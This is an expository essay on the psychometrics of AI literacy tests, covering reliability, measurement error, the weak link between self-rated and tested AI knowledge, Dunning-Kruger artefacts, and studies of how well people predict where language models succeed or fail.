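Alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting. If people's answers to different questions had nothing to do with each other, the variance of their total scores would be the sum of the variances of the single questions. When the answers go together, the totals vary more than that. For n questions,

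α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total scores)

A question scored as right or wrong has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who get it right. Hornberger and colleagues published this share for each of their 30 questions. For example, 84% of students got the question on programmability right, so its variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13. The 30 variances add up to 6.66. The total scores have a standard deviation of 4.82, so their variance is 23.2. Alpha for all 30 questions is therefore 30/29 × (1 − 6.66/23.2) = 0.74. Hornberger and colleagues report the same value for the 28 questions they kept.

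A high alpha can mean that some questions are redundant. Ranieri, Biagini and Cuomo (2025), in *AI Literacy in Higher Education*, got an alpha of 0.947 for a 40-question self-report scale. They took this as a sign of redundancy and cut the scale to 24 questions.

Shortening a test usually lowers alpha. In *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) picked 10 of their 28 questions, and alpha dropped from 0.74 to 0.61. The formula for test length predicts a larger drop, to 0.50. Alpha fell less than that partly because they favoured the questions that best distinguish stronger from weaker test-takers. They still advise using the short test only to compare groups.

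Researchers who borrow a scale sometimes read too much into such figures. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* reports an alpha of 0.88 for AILS, and *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation* reports 0.83. Both also cite the KMO value and Bartlett's test as evidence of structural validity, but these statistics only show that the answers correlate enough to make a factor analysis worthwhile.

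### How uncertain is one person's score?

None of the 16 scales in Lintner's review had evidence on measurement error, although anyone who uses a score to make a decision about a person needs it. COSMIN requires repeat testing for this, but we can make a rough estimate from alpha. The standard error of measurement is

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. Take the licensing official from earlier, and suppose that she takes AICOS-S. Its alpha of 0.71 gives √0.29 = 0.54, so the standard error is 0.54 standard deviations.

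To turn this into points, we need the standard deviation of the total scores, and the formula for alpha gives an upper limit. With 12 questions and an alpha of 0.71, the question variances must add up to 35% of the variance of the total scores. A right-or-wrong question has a variance of at most 0.25, so the 12 variances add up to at most 3. The variance of the total scores is then at most 3 / 0.35 = 8.6, and the standard deviation is at most 2.9. The real value is probably a little lower, because the median score is 8 out of 12. If two-thirds of people got each question right, the standard deviation would be 2.8.

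With a standard deviation of 2.8, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a 95% range extends about 3 points either way. If the official scores 8, the median, her range is 5 to 11. The published norms use 4 as the cut point for a low score and 11 for a high one, roughly the lowest and highest 15% of people. She could therefore be anywhere from just above the low group to in the high group. A colleague who scores 5 has a range of 2 to 8, so he could be in the low group or average.

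Comparing two scores is harder still, because both contain error. The standard error of a difference is √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so two people have to differ by at least 5 points before we can be 95% confident that the gap is more than random error. The same applies to one person's scores before and after a course. If the official starts at 8, she can gain at most 4 points, so even a perfect score after the course wouldn't be convincing evidence that she had learned anything.

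These figures are approximate. Errors are smaller near the top of the scale, where there is less room for them, and alpha does not account for day-to-day variation in a person's performance, which makes the true error larger. The figures are still accurate enough to rule out using AICOS-S to decide which officials may buy AI systems. Verí also warns that the norms do not provide a pass mark for the workplace.

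According to the formula for test length, the test would need about 44 questions of the same quality to raise its reliability from 0.71 to 0.90. The full AICOS has 51 questions but reaches only 0.83, so writing that many equally good questions is evidently hard.

Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. A single student's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Hornberger and colleagues tested nearly 500 students in each country, and scores had a standard deviation of 4.8, so the average of 500 scores has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

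### Repeat testing, translation and change

Before mid-2024, only two of the 16 scales, AILS and SNAIL, had evidence that people get similar scores when they retake them, and that evidence was weak. Self-report scales have a particular problem here, since a person's idea of a "good understanding" of AI may change even if their understanding doesn't.

The study by Hornberger and colleagues filled a gap that Lintner had found in the research on translation. They looked for questions that were easier in one country than in another for students of the same overall ability, a pattern called differential item functioning. They found two such questions and dropped both. German students did better than expected on one about how AI systems represent knowledge, and British and American students did better than expected on one about ethical principles. They found no such differences between men and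 women.

The check for unfair questions compares each question with the rest of the test, so it would not detect an English version that was harder throughout. German students did score higher, by 0.50 and 0.61 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.88. A real difference is plausible, because 26.5% of the German students had taken a course on AI, compared with 15.8% in the UK and 14.0% in the US. But the check can't rule out a general effect of translation.

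Three of the scales in Lintner's review had evidence that scores change when people learn. The evidence was strongest for AI-CI, a 20-question test for middle schools. Its developers based the questions on their own AI curriculum, so a rise in scores might only show that pupils had learned that curriculum. Showing that a different course improved pupils' judgement of AI would require separate evidence.

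### Why good fit is not enough

All of these calculations use only the pattern of answers, not the wording of the questions. Twelve well-made questions about chess openings could fit a one-factor model very well and have a high alpha, and those results would not change if someone labelled the test "AI literacy". Researchers need evidence from outside the test to find out what the factor is, as Cronbach and Meehl argued.

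Markus and colleagues collected such evidence for AICOS more thoroughly than most developers do. Scores correlated at 0.58 with 12 questions from two earlier AI tests, but only at 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy. People with a background in computer science scored higher than others. Scores also correlated at 0.42 with a follow-up quiz, which Markus and colleagues took as evidence that the test predicts performance.

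These results would probably be much the same if AICOS measured general technical education rather than knowledge of AI. About a fifth of the questions in AICOS came from one of the two earlier tests, so a good correlation with those tests was likely. The follow-up quiz consisted of five questions modelled on computer science and data science exams. Scores also rose with education, averaging 31.0 out of 51 for people with a degree and 26.9 for people without one. One way to separate these interpretations would be to test whether high scorers are better than equally educated low scorers at predicting which tasks a chatbot will complete.

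A question can also have good statistics even when its answer key is wrong. Suppose a popular course teaches that AI systems cannot do a certain task, and a new model then learns to do it. People who took the course will keep choosing the outdated answer. They will also do better on the rest of the test, so the question will still have high discrimination. Only someone who tests the new model will notice that the key is wrong.

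### How many questions are about what AI can do?

For some tests, developers publish enough detail to count how many questions cover each topic. The next table sorts the 28 questions in Hornberger's test, and the 10 in its short form, by the developers' labels and themes.

| What the questions are about | Full test | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works (data, training, decisions, the human role) | 14 | 5 |
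| What counts as AI and where people meet it | 8 | 2 |
| Ethics, law and social effects | 4 | 2 |
| What AI does well and badly | 2 | 1 |
| How to use AI tools | 0 | 0 |

Questions about current capabilities and limits make up 7% of the full test. Including a question on the capabilities of "weak AI" (systems built for limited tasks) raises the share to 11%. In the short form, the share is one question in ten.

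AICOS has 11 questions on understanding AI, 10 on applying it, 9 on generative AI, 8 on detecting it, 7 on creating it and 6 on ethics. None of these six sections is about AI's capabilities. Some questions may touch on them, most likely those on generative AI, although one of those nine is the question about what a prompt is. SAIL4ALL covers capabilities better, because one of its four subscales is "What can AI do?"

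A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that someone knows what AI can do. A separate score for capabilities wouldn't help much either, because two questions are too few to give a reliable score. The formula that relates reliability to test length gives a reliability of about 0.17 for two typical questions from Hornberger's test.

The results on those two questions are also hard to interpret. When Hornberger and colleagues tested students in December 2023, 41% correctly answered the question about where AI is superior to humans. Only 28% correctly answered the one about where humans are superior to AI, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. We can't tell from these percentages whether the students misunderstood AI's limits or whether many of them had a defensible view that differed from the answer key. The right answer to a question like that may also have changed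 since then.

Developers have good reason to avoid questions about what AI can do, since a test that stays valid for years is very useful to a school or a ministry. Hornberger and colleagues revised 12 questions to make them more "immune" to technological change, and Verí recommends testing durable principles where possible. But material on capability dates fastest, so making a test durable tends to remove the questions that the official most needs to answer.

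Developers may also have a statistical reason to leave out questions about what AI can do. In SAIL4ALL, the subscale on this topic was the only one with poor structure and internal consistency. The questions may be bad, but knowledge of capabilities may also be patchy, since someone who knows that chatbots invent references may not know how well AI reads X-rays. If so, answers to such questions will correlate weakly however well the questions are written, and developers who keep only questions whose answers correlate strongly will tend to drop them.

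Some researchers have written questions about capabilities anyway. One statement in a set published by IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, is that a chatbot has a high probability of correctly answering the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" That depends on whether the chatbot can look up a weather forecast, which the statement doesn't specify. Another statement is that AI systems do not yet understand language as well as humans do. People disagree about what "understand" means here, and the claim could go out of date.

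The response scale, on the other hand, is promising because people rate how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100%, so a researcher could check their calibration. However, the scoring file only averages these ratings, and that average rises when people feel surer, whether or not they know more.

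## Do people's ratings of their own AI knowledge match their test results?

Self-ratings are much cheaper than tests, but the published correlations between the two are all much closer to 0 than to 1. Researchers can measure this correlation by giving the same people both and comparing their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings rank people exactly as the test does, and 0 would mean that a self-rating doesn't help predict someone's test score.

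### People who took both

Three of the comparisons come from the team that developed MAILS and AICOS. Koch and colleagues gave 120 German-speaking adults the MAILS questionnaire and Hornberger's knowledge test, and the scores correlated at 0.21. Markus and colleagues compared MAILS with the full AICOS test in 514 adults and found the correlation of 0.04 mentioned earlier. They also compared the short forms of both in 2,131 adults and found a correlation of 0.05.

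Suppose a manager picks someone whose self-rating is in the upper half. If the correlation between self-ratings and test scores is 0.05, the chance that this person's test score is also in the upper half is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from a random pick. If the correlation is 0.21, the chance is about 57%.

One could object that MAILS and AICOS cover different topics. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *How to Assess AI Literacy* by basing their self-rating questionnaire and their test on the same framework. They gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers 13 statements to rate and 18 questions to answer, many of them set in a classroom. The ratings formed four groups and the test questions three. All 12 correlations between a rating group and a question group were positive, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24.

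Teachers' self-ratings predicted their test scores little better when both covered the same topic. Their ratings of their grasp of AI concepts correlated at 0.24 with their conceptual understanding on the test, but their ratings of their own AI ethics predicted it almost as well (0.23). Those ethics ratings correlated at only 0.11 with the part of the test that covers ethics. Self-rated skill at evaluating AI correlated at 0.10 with tested evaluation of its capabilities, and this pair is the closest to beliefs about what AI can do.

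Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, found similar results in Kentucky. In the first week of class, 212 engineering students answered 11 questions from GLAT and rated themselves on 10 statements adapted from AILS. Their test scores and self-ratings had a correlation of 0.07. Students with more experience of generative AI gave themselves higher ratings but answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the others.

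Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without building understanding. I would not put much weight on the lower scores, though, because the gap is only about half a question. At least one of the 11 answers also looks out of date. Students had to say that generative AI is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately, because its data may stop at a cutoff date. A chatbot that searches the web can find newer information, and experienced users are probably the most likely to know this.

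### Verí's pooled estimate

In September 2026, Verí pooled the three German-language correlations, weighting each study roughly by its number of participants. The AICOS-S study therefore received 77% of the weight. The pooled correlation is 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156.

That is a wide interval for 2,765 people. The method Verí prefers estimates the uncertainty from how much the studies differ. Because three studies give little information about how much studies in general differ, it then multiplies that estimate by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The conventional formula gives 0.018 to 0.092, which excludes zero. This hardly matters in practice, because even 0.156 would be too low for a self-rating to replace a test.

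The evidence behind the estimate is thin. All three studies come from one research programme, use versions of the same questionnaire and tested German speakers. The largest study also has an unresolved discrepancy. It reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, but that correlation among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about 0.02. The reported p-value would fit a sample of about 1,000, or a correlation of about 0.035. If the sample for this comparison was about 1,000, the pooled estimate rises only to about 0.06. Without this study, the estimate is 0.107, with an interval of −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be useful.

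The Kentucky result helps because it comes from a different team, country and questionnaire. Adding it to the other three with the same formulas leaves the pooled estimate at about 0.06 and narrows the interval to roughly 0 to 0.12. The Taiwanese study doesn't report a correlation between total scores, so it can't be included in this calculation. As a separate check, Verí averaged the study's 12 correlations to get 0.146 and added that value, which raised the pooled estimate to 0.079.

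The true correlation is therefore probably positive but small, and it may well differ between groups. Verí found further comparisons but did not finish extracting their numbers, so the estimate could still change.

### Could noisy instruments hide a real link?

Random error in either score weakens the correlation between them. If people's answers are noisy enough, even a strong link between what they think they know and what they do know will look weak. Psychologists have a standard correction for this:

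corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

AICOS-S has a reliability of 0.71. If we assume a reliability of 0.90 for the self-ratings, correcting the observed correlation of 0.05 for measurement error gives 0.05 / √(0.71 × 0.90) = 0.06. Using 0.77 instead, the reliability of the short form of MAILS in an earlier study, gives 0.07.

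The next table applies the correction to each study. An asterisk marks an assumed reliability.

| Study | Observed correlation | Reliability of self-rating | Reliability of test | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.90* | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| AICOS | 0.04 | 0.90* | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| AICOS-S | 0.05 | 0.90* | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Das and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
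| Zhang and colleagues, lowest of 12 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest of 12 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Noise therefore explains little of the gap. An observed correlation of 0.05 could reflect a true correlation of 0.5 only if both instruments had a reliability of about 0.1, and no developer would publish a scale that unreliable. Alpha overstates reliability a little, but even if both reliabilities were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be only 0.10.

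The correction can't rule out two other explanations. One is that everyone in a sample knows about the same amount, which leaves few differences for self-ratings to reflect. This might apply to engineering students in the same introductory course, but it is less convincing for the varied adults who took AICOS. The other is that both scores are accurate but measure different things. On MAILS, people rate how well they can handle AI, while on AICOS they answer questions such as what a prompt is, and someone could handle AI well but do badly on those questions.

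If self-ratings capture a practical skill that the tests miss, they should predict how well people work with AI. GLAT's developers had 83 people do tasks with generative AI after taking the test and rating their own ChatGPT skills. According to Verí, the test scores predicted performance better than the self-ratings did, and the self-ratings had a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant. This is one small study, but it does not support the idea that self-ratings capture such a skill.

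### Judging one's own work with AI

Even if people can't say how much they know about AI in general, they might still be able to judge how well they have done on a particular task with its help. One might also expect people who understand AI to judge this better. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, looked at both questions. (The journal version has a catchier title, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.)

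In the first study, 246 people in the US answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer, estimated at the end how many they had got right, and filled in the SNAIL self-report scale.

On average, participants got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5. Participants' confidence was also a weak guide to which of their answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

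People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, and 0.20 when the team repeated the study. Someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by about 0.8 more problems out of 20 than someone with an average self-rating. The correlations for the other two parts of SNAIL, critical appraisal and practical application, ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

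Fernandes and colleagues relied on self-reported AI literacy, which they list among their limitations, and nobody in the study took a test of AI knowledge. People who rated their technical understanding higher also gave higher estimates of their own performance (0.17), but they did not score higher (−0.06). In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's article about the study, team member Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact well with AI. But people who rate themselves highly on one questionnaire may simply do so on the next, which would be enough to produce the correlation. Repeating the study with the AICOS test in place of the SNAIL questionnaire would be a much better way to find out whether AI literacy makes people worse judges of their own work.

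The institute's headline is also overstated. The second study included a group without AI, and everyone could earn a small bonus for accurate estimates. On average, the 245 people with AI got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1, while the 207 people without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by almost 4 problems, so AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount.

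People overestimate their scores in some studies and underestimate them in others. *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 559 people and newer models, again found that people overestimated their scores, by about 2 problems out of 10. Their estimates had almost no relation to their scores (correlations between 0.07 and 0.10). But the team had picked the ten problems so that the models got half of them wrong. Anyone who expected a model like GPT-5 to do well on such problems, perhaps with good reason, would have guessed too high. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants underestimated their scores on a six-question test by between half a question and one question on average, both in the group without AI and in the four groups with it.

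### Why "overconfident" groups can be an artefact

Zhang et al. and Das et al. both suggest that the mismatch between ratings and scores may reflect the Dunning-Kruger effect. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. They argued that people need the same skills to do well as to notice that they are doing badly. Critics have replied that the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Others have since replicated it in large samples, but this doesn't settle the dispute because an artefact would also replicate.

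To see how the artefact arises, suppose everyone picks their self-rating at random. We rescale both scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtract the test score from the self-rating. The lowest-scoring quarter averages −1.27 on the test and 0 on the self-rating, so this group seems to overestimate itself by 1.27. The highest-scoring quarter seems to underestimate itself by the same amount. This pattern appears even though nobody in the example, whether a low or high scorer, has any insight into their own ability.

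More generally, if self-ratings and test scores correlate at r, then the gap between them correlates with the test score at

−√((1 − r) / 2)

If self-ratings and test scores have equal variance and a correlation of r = 0.05, the gap between them (self-rating minus test score) has a correlation of −0.69 with test scores. A researcher who analyzes this gap will therefore find a strong "Dunning-Kruger effect" in any such data where the two scores are nearly unrelated.

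The pattern appears even if everyone knows their own ability perfectly. If a test has a reliability of 0.71, perfect self-ratings would correlate with its scores at √0.71 = 0.84, and the gap between ratings and scores would still correlate with the scores at −0.28. Some of the lowest scorers had bad luck with the questions. Their self-ratings are right but their scores are too low, so they look overconfident when their scores are subtracted from their ratings. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on one measure tend to be closer to average on another.

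This matters for the six profiles that Zhang and colleagues found among the Taiwanese teachers. They used a statistical method that looks for clusters of people with similar patterns of scores:

- 43 teachers had high self-ratings and lower test scores ("overestimation");
- 59 had low self-ratings and near-average test scores ("underestimation");
- 40 had fairly high self-ratings and similarly high test scores;
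- 47 had average self-ratings and relatively high test scores;
- 99, in two profiles, were near the average on both.

If ratings and scores were unrelated, about one teacher in nine, or 32 of the 288, would be in the top third on self-ratings and the bottom third on the test, and another 32 would be the reverse. The profiles use different boundaries, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that they mostly restate the weak correlations. The profiles also can't show whether teachers in general overestimate themselves, because each score is relative to the sample average. A teacher who "overestimates" has a higher self-rating, compared with other teachers, than test score.

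The profiles are even weaker evidence about the effects of training. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier AI education is associated with fewer extreme mismatches, but when they analysed teachers with and without that education separately, they found a profile of overestimation only among those who had it. The counts are also inconsistent. The percentages for all 358 people who completed the survey imply that about 144 had learned about AI before, yet the analysis of 288 of them includes 186 teachers who had.

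Subtracting test scores from self-ratings is sometimes meaningless. Das and colleagues put agreement ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and note that the average self-rating, 0.64, is higher than the average test score, 0.58. But someone who agrees fairly strongly with "I can skillfully use generative AI tools" is not claiming that they would get 64% of test questions right.

### Analyses that avoid the problem

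The simplest improvement is to ask people to estimate their results in the same units as the test score. Fernandes and her colleagues, for example, asked "how many of the 20 logical reasoning problems do you think you solved correctly?" Subtracting the average score from the average estimate then shows how many problems people overestimated or underestimated by, and luck in individual scores largely cancels out across a big group.

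Comparing self-ratings with test results in the same units can still mislead if the researcher sorts people by score. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI advice, 35 of the 63 most accurate participants underestimated their performance on a first batch of tasks and only 7 overestimated it. Some of them had probably been lucky, and people near the top of a scale have little room to guess too high. A researcher can remove the effect of luck by sorting people by their scores on half of the questions and measuring their overestimation on the other half.

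Another approach is to compare groups at the same level of ability. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) did this with a large survey of Canadian adults' skills, such as literacy and numeracy. At equal measured proficiency, men and people with a degree were more likely to rate their own performance above what their scores supported. This comparison can still mislead when the test is noisy. If graduates are better on average, the same low score is more likely to understate a graduate's ability than a non-graduate's, so the graduate's higher self-rating may be partly right.

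Fernandes and colleagues went further and modelled luck explicitly. Each person has a skill θ, and their chance of solving a problem is Φ(θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The share of problems they think they solved depends on

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here b is a general tendency to guess too high, and σ measures how much estimates bunch together regardless of skill. If σ is 1, estimates follow skill, apart from the bias b. If σ is above 1 and b is above 0, the model produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

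For the earlier sample without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. According to the model, a weak participant who solves 16% of problems would estimate that they solved 33%, and a strong one who solves 84% would estimate 76%. For people with ChatGPT, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so the same two people would both guess too high, at 29% and 92%. In the second study, σ was again clearly above 1 without AI (1.53) and close to 1 with it (1.13).

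In the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026), who has no connection with MAILS, takes these results as evidence against the popular idea that AI simply amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. I think that is right, but the results don't settle the original dispute. The model gives everyone in a group the same σ, so it can't test whether weak participants are worse judges than strong ones. Participants also differed little in skill. In the first study, no participant who had ChatGPT scored above 16, more than half scored between 14 and 16, and 59% described relying heavily on its answers.

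### What self-report is good for

Self-ratings are the right way to measure confidence. In both studies of the logic problems, people who rated their AI literacy higher were also more confident in their answers, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.25. A training department may want to know who feels lost and so might avoid a useful tool, and who feels they have nothing to learn and so might not sign up for a course. Verí recommends self-report for such purposes, and for measuring trust in AI and dependence on it.

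People can also report what they do, which may be easier than judging how good they are. On the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, people report habits such as verifying AI output. Verí reports that people who scored higher judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. This is better evidence than most self-report scales have, and it suggests that questions about specific habits deserve more attention than general statements about being good with AI.

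Self-report is also useful alongside a test. Suppose the licensing official takes the 12-question AICOS-S and is then asked how many questions she got right. If she says 11 but got 5, she has probably overestimated herself, although on such a short test part of the gap could be bad luck. If she correctly says 5, she needs the same lessons but may already know that she does. The extra question takes a few seconds, and a general self-rating can't replace it, because rating yourself 4 out of 5 on "I understand AI" doesn't correspond to any number of right answers.

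## Can people predict where a model will succeed or fail?

The most direct way to find out whether people know what a model can do is to have them predict it. A researcher shows them some tasks, asks how likely a named model is to get each one right, and then runs the model on the same tasks. (Predicting what future models will do is a different problem.)

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, put a quiz online in which people predict where GPT-4 will succeed or fail. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) report in *PredictaBoard* that people who tried it did only marginally better than random guessing. We need a score to measure how far their predictions fell short of perfect, and in what way.

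### The Brier score

The usual choice is the Brier score. For each task, take the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), square it, and average over all n tasks:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − result)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose the official's chatbot solves 7 of 10 tasks, and she predicts a 70% chance of success on every task. Her squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 on each solved task and 0.7² = 0.49 on each failed one, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Her colleague predicts 90% for the seven tasks that the chatbot solves and 50% for the three that it fails. His score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.082, which is much better, even though his forecasts average 78%, 8 points above the chatbot's actual success rate.

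The Brier score can be split into two parts, calibration and refinement, which are both computed after grouping the tasks by the probability the person gave them. The calibration part is the squared gap between that probability and the actual success rate in each group, averaged over all tasks. Refinement measures how mixed the results are within each group. A group with success rate r contributes r(1 − r), which is zero if the chatbot solved all the group's tasks or none of them.

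| | Official | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 70% for every task | 90% for solved tasks, 50% for failed ones |
| Average overestimate | 0 points | 8 points |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.082 |
| Refinement part | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

AUC, in the last row, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly picked success got a higher probability than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half. (The figure of 62% for people's confidence in their own answers to the logic problems was an AUC.)

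The colleague only has to learn to give a much lower estimate when he would otherwise say 50%. The official has to learn which tasks the chatbot fails, and that is harder to teach.

A forecaster can rank problems usefully and still badly misjudge the chance of success on them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked mathematical conjectures and gave its probability of solving each one. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as success rates. An earlier study of 1,140 programming tasks, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), found that every model it tested overestimated its own success. A user therefore can't rely on a chatbot's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

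Brier scores for different models are not comparable. If a chatbot solves 95 of 100 tasks, someone who says 95% every time scores 0.0475, which is better than the colleague's 0.082, even though they can't tell the tasks apart. One remedy is to compare each forecaster with someone who always states the model's true average success rate. The colleague's error is 1 − 0.082/0.21 = 61% lower than that person's, and the official's is no lower. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a more elaborate score, also scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average.

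### From one answer to the next

People rarely have a model's test results, so they try it on a few tasks and guess how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called this guessing step the human generalisation function and were the first to measure it on a large scale.

In their survey, people saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to keeping track of who swapped places with whom. The survey did not name a model.

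For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model get a question about a television sitcom right, for example, probably won't affect what people think of its arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of responses that showed no change, the team ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they mostly used those pairs in the next stage. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

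People generalised in fairly predictable ways. From the text of two questions and whether the model got the first one right, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate of whether the model would get the second one right, with an AUC of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. Wrong answers also affected people's estimates more than right ones did. BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

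Vafa and colleagues then asked which models suit the way people generalise. A more capable model does not necessarily suit it better. For example, one model might do arithmetic and no other mathematics, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it answers 10 out of 10 questions correctly. A user who tries the second concludes that it can do all mathematics. If they give it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it answers 20 out of 30 correctly.

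To test real models, they used a score that depends on how serious mistakes are. If b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, the person gets b points when it does and α(1 − b) points when it doesn't. A large α means that trusting a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one. With α = 1, a sensible person uses the model when b is above 50%, and with α = 99, only when b is above 99%. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

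GPT-4 scored highest of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because, at the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. It is close to people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. On the questions each model fails, people would therefore give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being correct and Alpaca roughly 61%. Because of the rescaling, the score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model failed. Suppose GPT-4 failed 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca failed 60, and people accepted each answer with a probability equal to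 their belief that it was correct. They would accept about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The beliefs in this part of the study were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, for 500 sampled pairs of questions.

People were no more doubtful about the questions GPT-4 failed than about those a weak model failed. If anything, they were slightly less doubtful.

### Is a task that is hard for people hard for a model?

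When people have little other information about a model, they seem to judge it as they would judge a person. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person in an online sample. ChatGPT did no worse on the questions that people found hard than on the ones that people found easy.

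How difficult a question was for humans had no effect on ChatGPT's success on these questions, but participants expected it to. In the study, 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-point rise in the human failure rate, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than a human, but still overestimated its effect. They also lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one. This would be reasonable for a pupil, because failing an easy question suggests low ability, but it was a mistake for ChatGPT.

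Experience only partly corrected the habit. In another experiment, people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw each time whether their pick succeeded. Humans were better at one colour-coded set of tasks (78% against the AI's 66%), and the AI was far better at the other (66% against 23%). At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

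*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used other methods and similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

Models have changed a great deal since then. Most research on newer models has compared how difficult tasks are for humans and for models, without asking people to predict how models will perform. These comparisons still show how much assuming that a task is hard for a model because it is hard for a person would mislead someone today.

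How well people can predict where a model will succeed or fail depends on the task. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) found that questions that were easy for people were also easier for models, but that models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.47 between human performance and GPT-5's across 19 combinations of text task and language. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models also generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, so anyone who judged by how hard people found these puzzles would have badly underestimated the model.

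People can also still make the opposite error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simple tasks that models sometimes fail, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People typically needed only about a minute per task. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. But the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one model failed during development and at least three out of four people solved, so these failures can't show how difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related in general. Among everyday tasks, those that are harder for people are probably also harder for models, as was the case for the text tasks and the Dutch puzzles.

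Someone who predicts a model's performance from how hard a task is for people will therefore often be right today. They will be most wrong about failures that look absurd to a person, but such failures are rare. The five best models got 96% to 98% of these tasks right on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen the tasks to make models fail.

### Judging an answer after reading it

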